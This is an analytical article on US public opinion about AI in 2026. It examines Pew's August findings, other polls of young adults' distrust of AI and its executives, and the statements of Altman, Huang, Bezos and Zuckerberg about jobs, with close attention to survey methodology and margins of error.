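# Media and technology-industry reaction to Pew's August 2026 findings on concern about AI

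## What Pew asked and found in June 2026

On August 18, 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, reported that 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) into everyday life. Among adults under 30, 55% felt this way, the first majority Pew had found in that age group. Pew also found that 71% of all adults expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs. News outlets contrasted these figures with the technology industry's enthusiasm for AI, and many also cited other polls about distrust of the people who run it.

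*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) is a short release that gives the results of two questions, broken down by age. Pew has asked the concerned-or-excited question every year since 2021, and that series is the more interesting of the two. The jobs question has results only from 2024 and 2026.

### The survey

Pew put both questions to members of its American Trends Panel, a group of US adults who take its surveys regularly. Pew doesn't accept volunteers. It draws a random sample of home addresses from the Postal Service's delivery list, writes to each one, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join. The list covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, so nearly every adult has some chance of selection. Before 2018, Pew recruited panelists by dialing random telephone numbers.

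Pew surveyed panelists from June 22 to 28, 2026. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 3,488 of the 4,069 panelists in the sample responded, 3,362 of them online and 126 by telephone. This 86% response rate counts only people who were already on the panel. About 12% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active in June 2026. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

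Pew corrects for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the population on age, sex, education, race, party, 2024 vote and several other traits. These include how often people use the internet, which helps in a survey about technology. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that none of these traits captures. If people who refuse surveys are warier of AI than otherwise similar people who accept them, the result will be off by an unknown amount.

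The last interviews took place seven weeks before publication, so nothing executives said or newspapers printed in July and August can have influenced the answers.

### The wording

The concerned-or-excited question asks people how, on the whole, they feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". Respondents choose among "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" and "equally concerned and excited". Pew swaps the order of the first two at random and always puts "equally" last.

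The question has no "not sure" option, so someone who feels neither concern nor excitement can only pick "equally" or skip it, and just 1% skipped it. The 37% who chose "equally" in 2026 therefore probably include some people with no strong feeling, as well as people with strong feelings both ways.

Pew's jobs question begins "Thinking about the U.S. over the next 20 years" and continues "do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to…". Respondents could answer more jobs, fewer jobs, not much difference, or not sure. Pew was asking them to forecast the effect on the whole country. It did not ask about their own jobs or whether the prospect worried them. Many people who expect fewer jobs are no doubt unhappy about it, but McClain and Park's headline, which has young adults "concerned it will take jobs", claims more than this question measured.

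### Six years of answers

The table shows the percentage of all adults who gave each answer to the concerned-or-excited question, with the dates of each Pew Research Center survey.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov 1–7, 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| Dec 12–18, 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| Jul 31–Aug 6, 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| Aug 12–18, 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
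| Jun 9–15, 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| Jun 22–28, 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all the change came between December 2022 and August 2023, when concern jumped 14 points. It has hardly moved since. In 2021 there were about two concerned adults for every excited one, and now there are almost six. More than a third of adults still say they are equally concerned and excited. With this group included in both figures, 89% of adults feel at least as much concern as excitement, and 46% feel at least as much excitement as concern.

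The pattern by age is less clear. Each cell below shows the percentage who are more concerned than excited, followed in parentheses by the percentage who are more excited than concerned.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31 (25) | 34 (21) | 41 (13) | 43 (11) |
| 2022 | 29 (19) | 34 (18) | 43 (14) | 45 (10) |
| 2023 | 42 (17) | 48 (13) | 59 (7) | 61 (4) |
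| 2024 | 39 (19) | 47 (14) | 56 (7) | 59 (4) |
| 2025 | 47 (14) | 48 (15) | 52 (7) | 56 (4) |
| 2026 | 55 (11) | 51 (12) | 47 (8) | 59 (4) |

In every age group from 30 up, most or all of the rise in concern came by 2023. Concern among people aged 30 to 49 rose 14 points by then and only 3 more in the next three years. Among adults under 30, it was 31%, 29%, 42%, 39%, 47% and 55% in successive surveys, so 16 points of the 24-point rise have come since 2024.

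McClain and Park described this contrast but did not mention that, in the same table, concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen every year since 2023, from 59% to 47%. The national total was 52% in both 2023 and 2026 because that 12-point fall roughly offset a 13-point rise among the under-30s. The share of under-30s who are concerned was 17 points below the older group's in 2023 and is now 8 points above it.

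The jobs question shows a broader shift. These are the percentages expecting fewer jobs:

| Group | 2024 | 2026 | Rise in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 64 | 71 | 7 |
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 | 12 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 | 8 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 | 3 |
| 65+ | 58 | 63 | 5 |

The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. The share who thought AI would make little difference fell from 14% to 10%, and the share who were not sure fell from 16% to 14%.

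### How much of this could be chance

Because Pew surveyed 3,488 people rather than every adult, each percentage has a margin of error, a range that allows for chance in who was sampled. Pew states the margin at 95% confidence. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that if the same survey were run 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within the margin of the true figure. For all adults in June 2026 the margin is 1.8 points, so 52% means somewhere between 50.2% and 53.8%.

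The margin of error for a change between two surveys is wider than for either survey alone, because both are uncertain. The 2025 survey reached 5,023 people and had a margin of 1.6 points. Combined in the usual way with the 2026 margin of 1.8 points, that gives a margin of √(1.6² + 1.8²), or about 2.4 points, for the change between the two years. Concern rose by 2 points, which is within that margin, so Pew's data cannot show whether the country as a whole became more concerned over that year. The 52% figure is also not a new high. Pew got the same result in 2023 from 11,201 people, with a margin of 1.4 points, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023). The rise since 2021 is 15 points, about six times what chance would readily explain.

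Margins for subgroups are wider because fewer people are in them. The August 18 release gives no margin for the under-30s, but Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, drew on the same survey and listed one. There were 569 respondents aged 18 to 29, with a margin of 4.7 points. (A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 4.1. Weighting adds the rest.)

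The 55% figure very likely reflects a majority, but this is not certain. The range around it runs from 50.3% to 59.7%, so the low end is only just above half. Pew also rounds to whole numbers, and if the unrounded figure were 54.6%, the low end would fall to 49.9%.

"For the first time" is correct about Pew's own readings, but a little less certain as a claim about young Americans. In 2025, Pew found that 47% of under-30s were more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) lists 761 people in that group and a margin of error of 4.2 points, so the true figure could have been as high as 51.2%. It is therefore harder to determine the year in which the share of young Americans passed 50%, though the exact year isn't very important because nothing special happens at that level.

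The 8-point rise in concern since 2025 has a combined margin of error of 6.3 points, so it probably reflects a real change, though one that could be as small as 2 points or as large as 14. The 2021 figure comes from a group of 895 people and has a margin of 5.0 points, according to Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022). The 24-point rise since then has a combined margin of 6.9 points, which puts the true rise between 17 and 31 points, so sampling error cannot plausibly explain it.

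Pew changed the question's wording after 2021, which complicates comparisons over time. The original version opened with a sentence defining AI and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". But the first survey with the new wording, in December 2022, produced almost the same results. The figure for all adults was 38%, against 37% with the old wording, and for under-30s it was 29%, against 31%. The rise among under-30s is 26 points if measured from 2022 and 24 if measured from 2021. Pew also began including some telephone interviews in 2024, but these made up under 4% of the 2026 sample.

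Young adults do not stand out as the most worried group. They are 4 points below people over 65 and 4 points above those aged 30 to 49. Both gaps are within the margin of error, which is why McClain and Park called the three groups "on par". Only the 8-point gap with people aged 50 to 64 exceeds the margin. Young adults are unusual in how quickly and recently they reached this level of concern.

The same arithmetic supports the change on jobs. The 7-point change among all adults is well beyond the combined margin of 2.4 points. The 12-point rise among adults under 30 would be within the range of chance only if that group's 2024 margin exceeded 11 points, and it was surely much smaller, since that year's survey included 5,410 adults. However, the 3-point rise among people aged 50 to 64 is smaller than that group's 2026 margin alone.

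### What the release did not measure

Pew did not ask in the release whether jobs are what people fear most about AI, though readers could easily conclude that they are, because a question about concern appears next to one about jobs. When Pew has asked about reasons, the answer has depended on the question. In 2021 it asked the more-concerned respondents to explain why in their own words, and loss of jobs came first, at 19%, ahead of surveillance and privacy at 16%. In August 2024 it gave all respondents a list of seven worries. Pew Research Center (2025) found 78% extremely or very concerned about AI being used to impersonate people and 56% about job loss, which came sixth.

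In June 2025 Pew tried a third approach, asking people who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reported that the most common answer, at 27%, was the erosion of human abilities and connections. In the full results, 9% named job loss, which ranked behind inaccurate information, loss of human control, and criminal or other bad uses (Pew Research Center, 2025). Job worries may well have moved up since then, given the shift in answers to the jobs question, but that is a guess.

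The question also doesn't measure hatred of AI. Its three answers record whether concern or excitement is stronger, but not how strong either one is, so a mildly uneasy person and a furious one would choose the same answer. Many of the more-concerned adults use AI anyway. Kikuchi and her co-authors found that 21% of them turn to chatbots for health information, compared with 60% of the more-excited adults.

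The release also did not include any question about executives, technology companies, or whether people believe what the industry tells them. The closest Pew has come is an August 2024 question about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence, while 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. A similar share, 62%, had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

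Pew once measured something similar to a gap between the people who make AI and the public. In the second half of 2024, it surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States and asked them both of the questions in the August 2026 release. Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public that year, and 39% expected fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public. The experts had presented or published work at AI conferences, according to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Pew cautions that the results represent only those who replied, and it did not set out to sample company executives.

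## Young Americans' distrust of AI and its executives in the news before August 18

Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) appeared on August 18, the day Pew reported that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI. Axios had published much the same news on April 9 in *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), which covered a Gallup survey. On March 30, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had reported that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to cut jobs and that Gen Z, the generation now in its teens and twenties, was the most pessimistic.

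### Gallup's survey in April

Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 between February 24 and March 4, 2026. The Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures commissioned the survey. Respondents rated statements that began "Artificial intelligence makes me…" and ended with a feeling, on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The table shows the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed, as reported in Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026).

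| Feeling | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily AI users, 2026 | People who never use AI, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curious | not asked | 49 | 69 | 28 |
| Anxious | about the same as 2026 | 42 | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 22 | 31 | 18 | 59 |
| Excited | 36 | 22 | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 27 | 18 | 38 | 2 |

The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 3.6 points. If the 2025 survey's margin was similar, a change of more than about 5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The changes in anger, excitement and hope were all larger than that.

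Gallup asked about each feeling separately, so a person could report being both curious and angry, whereas Pew's question made people weigh concern against excitement. The two results are compatible, but Gallup's has the advantage of showing who got angrier. Anger among daily users barely changed over the year, so most of the rise must have come from people who use AI less often or never. Daily users' excitement, however, fell 18 points, and their hope fell 11.

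It is less clear why anger rose. Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, told Axios that AI might be hurting entry-level workers' prospects, and noted that the oldest members of the generation were the angriest. Consistent with his explanation, 48% of respondents with jobs thought AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. But Gallup didn't ask the angry respondents what they were angry about, and many respondents were also worried about education. Eight in ten of all respondents thought AI tools were likely to make learning harder in the future. That view was also more common among older respondents, held by 83% of adults and 74% of school students, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026).

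The sponsor's press release, Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), used a stronger word than anger, though resentment was not one of the five feelings measured. Anger was a fair choice for a headline because it had risen more than the other negative feelings, but curiosity and anxiety were both more common.

### Booing at graduation ceremonies

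In May, Gloria Caulfield, a Florida real estate executive, told graduates of the University of Central Florida that AI was the next Industrial Revolution. They booed her, and the video went viral. Later that month, students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, when he praised AI in a commencement speech. According to University Herald's *University of Arizona Students Boo Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026), some students were already protesting over Schmidt's record, so some of the booing may have had little to do with AI.

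In *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs*, the New York Post columnist Schlott (2026) counted at least 25 graduating classes that heard speeches about AI that year. She wrote that some speakers were booed for praising the technology and others were cheered for criticizing it. The cheers suggest that students were reacting to what speakers said about AI and weren't simply tired of hearing about it. However, nobody counted how many people in any audience booed, and a speech that drew polite applause was unlikely to go viral. The ceremonies gave reporters a memorable scene to put beside the polls, but they are weak evidence of how common the feeling was.

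### Executives who had not noticed

In mid-May, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* opened with Caulfield's speech. The article suggested that she could have avoided the jeers by checking the polls, and cited Gallup's finding that only 18% of young people felt hopeful about AI. It also reported that executives at several frontier labs, which build the most advanced AI models, had been "surprised by the negative opinions" in earlier conversations with Axios.

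Axios drew an early version of the contrast that outlets would draw in August between the industry's mood and the public's, but its evidence was thin. It did not name the executives, say how many there were, or date the conversations. The only executive it quoted as unaware of the backlash was Rahul Vohra of Superhuman Mail, which makes an AI email assistant. When told about the polling, he replied, "We don't really see that." Vohra does not run a frontier lab, and he may have been talking about his own customers.

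The article also explained why the polls mattered to investors. Developers had canceled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, and Morgan Stanley analysts described public opposition as a constraint on the industry. Axios also noted that opinion was more favorable abroad. In 2025, 59% of people surveyed worldwide expected AI to do more good than harm.

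Its American figures included a new Economist/YouGov poll. The poll found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (YouGov, 2026), but its results for young adults were more mixed than the phrase "hate wave" suggests. Young adults were more likely than older people to worry that AI would replace jobs they depended on, but also more likely to believe that it would bring economic gains for everyone.

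### Pew's June report

On June 17, Pew released results from a survey of 5,119 members of its American Trends Panel, conducted from February 17 to 23. Pew asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 16% of adults expected a positive effect, 40% a negative one and 31% an equal mix, while 13% were not sure. This survey was separate from the one behind the August release and did not include the concerned-or-excited question.

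Two months before the August release, young adults were the age group most pessimistic about AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 14% a positive one. Among people 65 and older, the figures were 35% and 15%. Most of the remaining difference was in the share who were unsure, 21% of the oldest group and 8% of the youngest. Under-30s were also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally, at 37%, even though two-thirds of them used chatbots.

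Pew found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and the share varied little by age, from 61% to 65%. The answer options probably explain why Pew's figure is lower than YouGov's 71%. Pew offered "not sure", and 16% chose it, while YouGov's three reported answers add up to 100%, leaving no share for unsure respondents. Excluding unsure respondents raises Pew's figure to 75%.

Pew also repeated its 2024 question about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. As in 2024, 59% had little or no confidence. That share rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%.

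The headlines combined growing use with growing doubt:

- ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) led with use, adding that people were turning to chatbots even for information about their own health. Skepticism of AI companies came in the line below.
- TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) led with doubt and put the rise in chatbot use second.
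- The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) continued with the 40% who expected AI to make society worse and the two-thirds who did not trust the government to regulate it.

"Just 16%" is accurate, but readers might assume that the other 84% expected harm, when nearly a third of adults expected equal amounts of good and bad. None of the three headlines mentioned young people or executives. In June, editors were asking why people kept using something they distrusted, and executives did not enter the coverage until August.

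### CNBC's poll on nine industry figures

Two polls of Americans aged 18 to 34 came out that month. The polling firm Generation Lab conducted both, one with CNBC and one with Axios, but they had different respondents and asked mostly different questions.

On August 13, CNBC published a poll in which Generation Lab gave 1,088 people nine names and asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" The percentages who answered "don't trust" come from Wilkins (2026), *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, and TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. Figures marked "about" are available only in rounded form.

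| Name | Position | Don't trust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alex Karp | CEO, Palantir | 81 |
| Peter Thiel | Chairman, Palantir | 79 |
| Sundar Pichai | CEO, Alphabet (Google) | about 75 |
| Dario Amodei | CEO, Anthropic | about 75 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | CEO, Meta | 71 |
| Elon Musk | CEO, SpaceX | 70 |
| Jensen Huang | CEO, Nvidia | about 70 |
| Sam Altman | CEO, OpenAI | 69 |
| Satya Nadella | CEO, Microsoft | 65 |

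Outlets reported different levels of distrust in Altman. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* put it at about 75%, which would tie him with Pichai and Amodei. The 69% figure is more likely to be right, since TechSpot reported that 31% trusted him, second only to Nadella.

Altman's 31% and 69% add up to 100%, and so do Nadella's 35% and 65%. It appears that either respondents could choose only "trust" or "don't trust", or Generation Lab dropped everyone who gave no opinion before calculating the percentages. If there were only two choices, a respondent who had never heard of Satya Nadella still had to pick one, and "don't trust" is the natural answer about a stranger. This might be why Pichai and Amodei did worse than Musk and Zuckerberg, who are controversial but far more famous. The reported results include no question on name recognition, so this is a guess.

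Each of the nine figures was distrusted by a majority of participants, but Wilkins made the different claim that the vast majority did not trust "any of the nine figures". Since 35% trusted Nadella, no more than 65% can have distrusted all nine, and the real share could be much lower. Added together, the trust percentages imply that the average respondent trusted about two and a half of the nine.

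The headlines went further than the question in other ways. "Hate" is a strong word for a lack of trust that someone will act responsibly. TechRadar used "increasingly", but its article gave no earlier poll for comparison. Gizmodo's "overwhelmingly distrusted" was closer to what Generation Lab asked.

The rest of the poll got less attention. Forty-five percent of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on their own careers, and 10% expected a positive one. Forty percent said the federal government should set rules for AI, 36% chose an independent expert body, and 8% said nobody should regulate it. Wilkins mentioned only the 40%, which makes support for regulation look like a minority view, although at least three-quarters of respondents wanted some kind of rules. Sixty percent wanted data center construction to slow down, and 15% wanted it to speed up.

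### Axios' poll on lost jobs

Generation Lab conducted the other poll of 1,075 respondents from July 29 to August 4. Axios' *Youth poll* opened with the finding that 27% believed they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI.

Nobody can turn that figure into a rate of job loss, because it combines people who lost a job with people who only know someone who did. Each respondent knows many people, and several may have the same person in mind. The figure also depends on respondents knowing why an employer let someone go, and often they can't know that. Axios cautioned that research suggests the true share of job losses from AI is smaller, and described the result as a sign of suspicion and fatalism.

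The same respondents were less hostile to AI itself than the opening suggests. In the previous month, 61% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 20% Claude. Axios reported that 71% were "as comfortable or more comfortable" with AI than a year earlier, but that figure would include anyone who was deeply uncomfortable in both years.

### Whom Generation Lab reached

Gallup and Pew both recruit their panels at random, Gallup from addresses and telephone numbers and Pew from addresses. In Gallup's April survey, 877 respondents were adult panel members. The other 695 were aged 14 to 18, and Gallup reached them through parents on the panel. Pew's figures for under-30s include no one younger than 18.

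Much less information is available about Generation Lab's sampling. Axios called the sample "representative" and listed respondents' education (244 had a high school diploma or less, 457 some college or an associate's degree, and 374 a bachelor's degree or more). Generation Lab similarly described a 2024 poll as using "a demographically representative sample frame of young people". Such a sample should resemble the population on traits such as education, but these descriptions don't show whether Generation Lab picked people at random or let them volunteer.

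The stated margin of error is also a little too small. Axios gave it as 3.01 points, which is almost exactly the margin for a simple random sample of 1,075 people and leaves out the uncertainty that weighting adds. With an adjustment for weighting as large as the one in the Annenberg survey, discussed below, the margin would be nearly 4 points. This hardly affects a finding like 81% distrust, but it means the small gaps in the middle of the CNBC ranking aren't worth interpreting.

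Bennett (2024), in *Younger Americans Share Similar Issue Attitudes By Survey Mode*, compared 4,000 people under 35 recruited by methods including live phone calls, text messages, online panels and social media. Their views on issues were similar across methods, but their party loyalties and voting intentions differed. If the same holds here, the Generation Lab poll's answers on AI are more reliable than its answers on the two parties.

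### Distrust of AI executives or distrust of everyone

The young adults in these polls were unhappy about more than AI. In the Axios poll, 66% disapproved of President Trump's performance and 48% rated the economy "poor". When asked which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, 36% chose neither, 26% chose the Democrats and 22% chose the Republicans. "They're kind of thumbs-down on everything," said Cyrus Beschloss, Generation Lab's chief executive, who thought AI made an easy "faceless" culprit. In CNBC's poll, nearly 80% viewed the economy negatively, about the same as the share who distrusted Thiel or Karp. Young Americans were already pessimistic in fall 2025, when the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* found that only 13% thought the country was heading in the right direction.

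These respondents might have distrusted anyone in a position of power. Generation Lab could have tested this by also asking about leaders outside AI, such as the head of a bank or an airline. If 70% distrusted them too, the result for AI executives would be much less interesting. The pollster could also have checked whether people who trusted neither party were especially likely to distrust Altman or Musk. The reported results include neither comparison, and readers can't make the second by combining the polls, because different people rated the executives and the parties.

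The 16-point gap between Nadella and Karp is some evidence that the distrust was not completely general. But that gap may have little to do with AI. Karp's company, Palantir, which ranked last, sells data-analysis software to the military and other government agencies, and people may object to that or to the politics of its leaders. Pew's February figures point toward a broader distrust, since more adults lacked confidence in the government on AI (67%) than in companies (59%), although those figures cover all ages. General distrust probably accounts for a good part of the 65% who would not trust even Nadella, but these polls don't measure how much. Amodei made a similar argument about his industry on August 15, describing AI as the latest case of a wider loss of trust in companies and governments.

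### The Annenberg survey

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on August 10 by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, offers a better check on the Generation Lab polls. It reports on a panel that, like Pew's, is based on random selection. The center surveyed 1,330 adults from February 17 to March 20 and 1,320 from June 16 to July 19. Because 1,241 people took part both times, the center could see whether individuals had changed their minds.

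The two surveys show no sign that young people turned further against AI in general while the stories about booing and hate waves were appearing. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years went from 53% to 47%. Only 222 people of that age took the first survey and 213 the second, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 9 points and the apparent improvement may not be real. Among all adults, the share went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. The spring result for young people is close to Pew's from the same weeks, when 48% of under-30s expected a negative effect on society.

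Opposition to building new data centers locally rose from 49% to 61% among all adults and from 58% to 70% among those under 30.

The center's questions overlap with a few of those in the CNBC poll, but the results are only loosely comparable because the wording and age ranges differ.

| Subject | CNBC and Generation Lab, ages 18–34 | Annenberg, ages 18–29, June–July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | 45% expect AI to hurt their careers, 10% to help | 69% expect AI to hurt employment and jobs, 6% to help |
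| Regulation | 8% say AI shouldn't be regulated | 9% say the government has done too much to regulate AI |
| Data centers | 60% want construction slowed, 15% sped up | 70% oppose new ones in their area, 8% support them |

The answers lean the same way on all three subjects, and a badly skewed sample would probably have produced a clearer mismatch somewhere. One would expect the gap on work from the questions, since people are usually gloomier about the country's jobs than about their own. Another Annenberg result shows how large that difference can be. In the spring, 29% of adults under 30 were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and 58% were not. Among people aged 30 to 49, 44% were worried. These figures count against the simpler explanation that young adults dislike AI because they expect it to take the jobs they have. Hrynowski's idea that young people are angry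 about entry-level work could still be right, since someone can feel secure in a current job and still fear for the next one.

The center asked nothing about executives, so no survey with a randomly selected sample backs up the figures for Karp, Altman and the others.

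## What technology executives said about jobs in 2026

While pollsters were recording these worries, four of the best-known people in the technology industry said publicly that fears about AI and jobs were exaggerated or misplaced. On August 19, the day after Pew's release, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* collected their remarks and described them as attempts to calm people down. The four men had spoken on different occasions over the previous three months and had made different claims, any of which could be true even if the others were false.

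| Speaker | When and where in 2026 | Claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI | May 26, bank conference in Sydney | AI has cost fewer jobs than he feared, and no "jobs apocalypse" is coming | Unemployment rising in the kinds of work AI can do |
| Jensen Huang, CEO of Nvidia | Interview with the broadcaster CNA, reported May 26 | Chief executives use AI as an excuse for layoffs | Firms cutting staff after AI has taken over their work |
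| Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon | June 17, VivaTech conference in Paris | AI will create a shortage of workers | People looking for work outnumbering vacancies as AI spreads |
| Mark Zuckerberg, CEO of Meta | August 10, essay on Meta's website | New occupations will appear, and employment will grow over time | Too few jobs in the new occupations to replace the old ones |

### Altman on the jobs that AI has not taken

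Altman spoke by video link to Matt Comyn, chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, at a conference the bank was hosting. According to CommBank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), he said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". As an example, he said he had expected AI to do much more damage to entry-level office work and was delighted to have been mistaken. He was admitting that he had been too pessimistic, which readers could easily miss in TechRadar's summary that he "admitted the company was wrong" while also playing down a jobs apocalypse.

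Altman explained his change of mind with a story about his inbox, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). He had let an AI answer his messages under the name "Sam's AI", then went back to answering some himself because he found that people care about dealing with other people. He concluded that many jobs have a "human part" that AI will not replace. He cited no employment figures, and he said the risk he had once warned about "still may" come to pass.

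The claim about the past can be checked against employment statistics. The forecast has weaker support, because people who write to Altman want to hear from him personally, and few customers feel that way about a junior analyst. Altman had also been less reassuring earlier in the year. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying he expected AI's effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years, and The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reported that he had described customer service jobs as "totally, totally gone" in the near future. These statements don't strictly contradict what he said in Sydney, since a whole occupation can disappear without total employment collapsing.

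### Huang on AI as an excuse

Asianet Newsable quoted Huang telling CNA that other chief executives who connect AI to job losses are "just too lazy" and want to "sound smart". He said AI had become useful only six months earlier, so it could not explain layoffs from two years earlier.

If AI did become useful that recently, he had a good point about layoffs in 2024, but his argument doesn't apply to those in 2026. By his dating, AI had been useful since about November 2025, so it could have replaced some of the people who lost their jobs the following spring. TechRadar nevertheless reported his remark as applying to layoffs "throughout the first half of 2026".

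AI can also cause layoffs without doing anyone's work, when employers cut jobs to pay for data centers. According to Asianet Newsable, Reuters reported that Meta planned to cut more than 20% of its workforce, partly to offset its rising spending on AI.

Huang was describing AI washing, in which a company blames AI for layoffs that have other causes. Altman had acknowledged in February that this happens. Huang had gone further at Nvidia's conference earlier in the year, where he said that companies cutting staff because of AI were "out of imagination", the Miami Herald reported. In his view, companies with imagination would use AI to do more with more people.

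Huang also told CNA that more jobs are likely within five years, because productive companies grow and larger companies hire. CNA's *From barbecue diplomacy to AI deals* (2026) repeated the forecast in June. His reasoning has often held for individual firms, but it is less certain for a whole economy, because one company can grow by taking customers from another that then shrinks. Huang also told workers that they would lose their jobs not to AI but "to somebody who learned AI better than you". This is weak reassurance, since the worker in his example still loses the job.

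### Bezos on a coming labor shortage

Bezos predicted three times in four weeks that AI would create a labor shortage. *‘AI is going to create a labor shortage’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he made the prediction at VivaTech on June 17, where he said he "totally" disagreed that AI would make people redundant. He explained his reasoning more fully in two earlier television interviews.

On May 20 he told CNBC that AI would make the economy so productive, and goods so cheap, that many two-earner households would manage on one income and one partner would stop working. "That's why we're going to have a labor shortage," he said. On June 11, in CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), he added that some people would give up overtime.

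In a shortage of this kind, employers would struggle to fill posts because fewer people wanted them, and the number of people at work could fall. Gioino's headline, which had Bezos seeing "more jobs being created", better fits Bezos's other argument, that human wants are endless and AI will remove the obstacles to meeting them, so demand for labor will rise. Entrepreneur's *Jeff Bezos Isn’t Worried About AI Taking Jobs* reported him saying that even if a task needs only a tenth as many workers, AI will open up far more than ten times as many opportunities. If each piece of work takes a tenth of the labor, total employment rises only when the amount of work grows more than tenfold. Whether it will grow that much is uncertain, and Bezos offered past inventions such as the plow and the steam engine as evidence.

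The argument about households also has a gap, because it assumes that the gains reach ordinary families while they still have an income. When CNBC's David Faber asked whether the rewards would be shared, Bezos replied that inventions "can't help but be shared", and mentioned penicillin and the iPhone. Those examples show that useful products spread, but not that a worker whose skills have lost their value will be able to afford them, or that the partner who stops working will have chosen to.

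Bezos, Amazon's executive chair, also told CNBC's Andrew Ross Sorkin that the company's layoffs were "not because of AI." But Gioino listed Amazon among the companies that had cited AI as a driver of cuts. The American Bazaar put Amazon's cuts at around 30,000 corporate roles since late 2025 and attributed them partly to efficiency gains from AI. If Bezos was right, Amazon had blamed AI for layoffs it didn't cause, which is the practice Huang complained about.

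### Zuckerberg on new kinds of work

Zuckerberg's Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, is mostly about who should control superintelligence, by which he means AI beyond human capacity. Osmonbekov (2026) reported its publication on August 10. On work, Zuckerberg predicted "more employment over time rather than less" and described occupations that are rare today, including one-person studios designing custom toys or furniture, "world builders" who create games and stories, and "personal biologists" who use AI to devise treatments for individual patients. He expected companies to become smaller and more numerous.

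Zuckerberg supported his prediction partly with history. He wrote that 90% of people were farmers before the industrial revolution and that nobody worked as an app developer a generation ago. These examples are a fair reason to expect new occupations, but they are little help in predicting how long the change will take or who will get the work. A 50-year-old bookkeeper, for example, is unlikely to become a "personal biologist". Zuckerberg's prediction is also compatible with heavy job losses, because new occupations can appear while old ones disappear.

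His more original argument was that compute, the processing power AI runs on, will always be limited, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. If AI can invent extremely valuable things, he reasoned, it will make more sense to use compute for that than for automating jobs people already do. Economists call this comparative advantage. It can make sense to leave a task to a person even when a machine does it better, if the machine has something more valuable to do. But this holds only as long as the person is cheaper than the compute that would replace them. As compute gets cheaper, the wage at which that is true will fall, so people might keep their jobs but be paid less.

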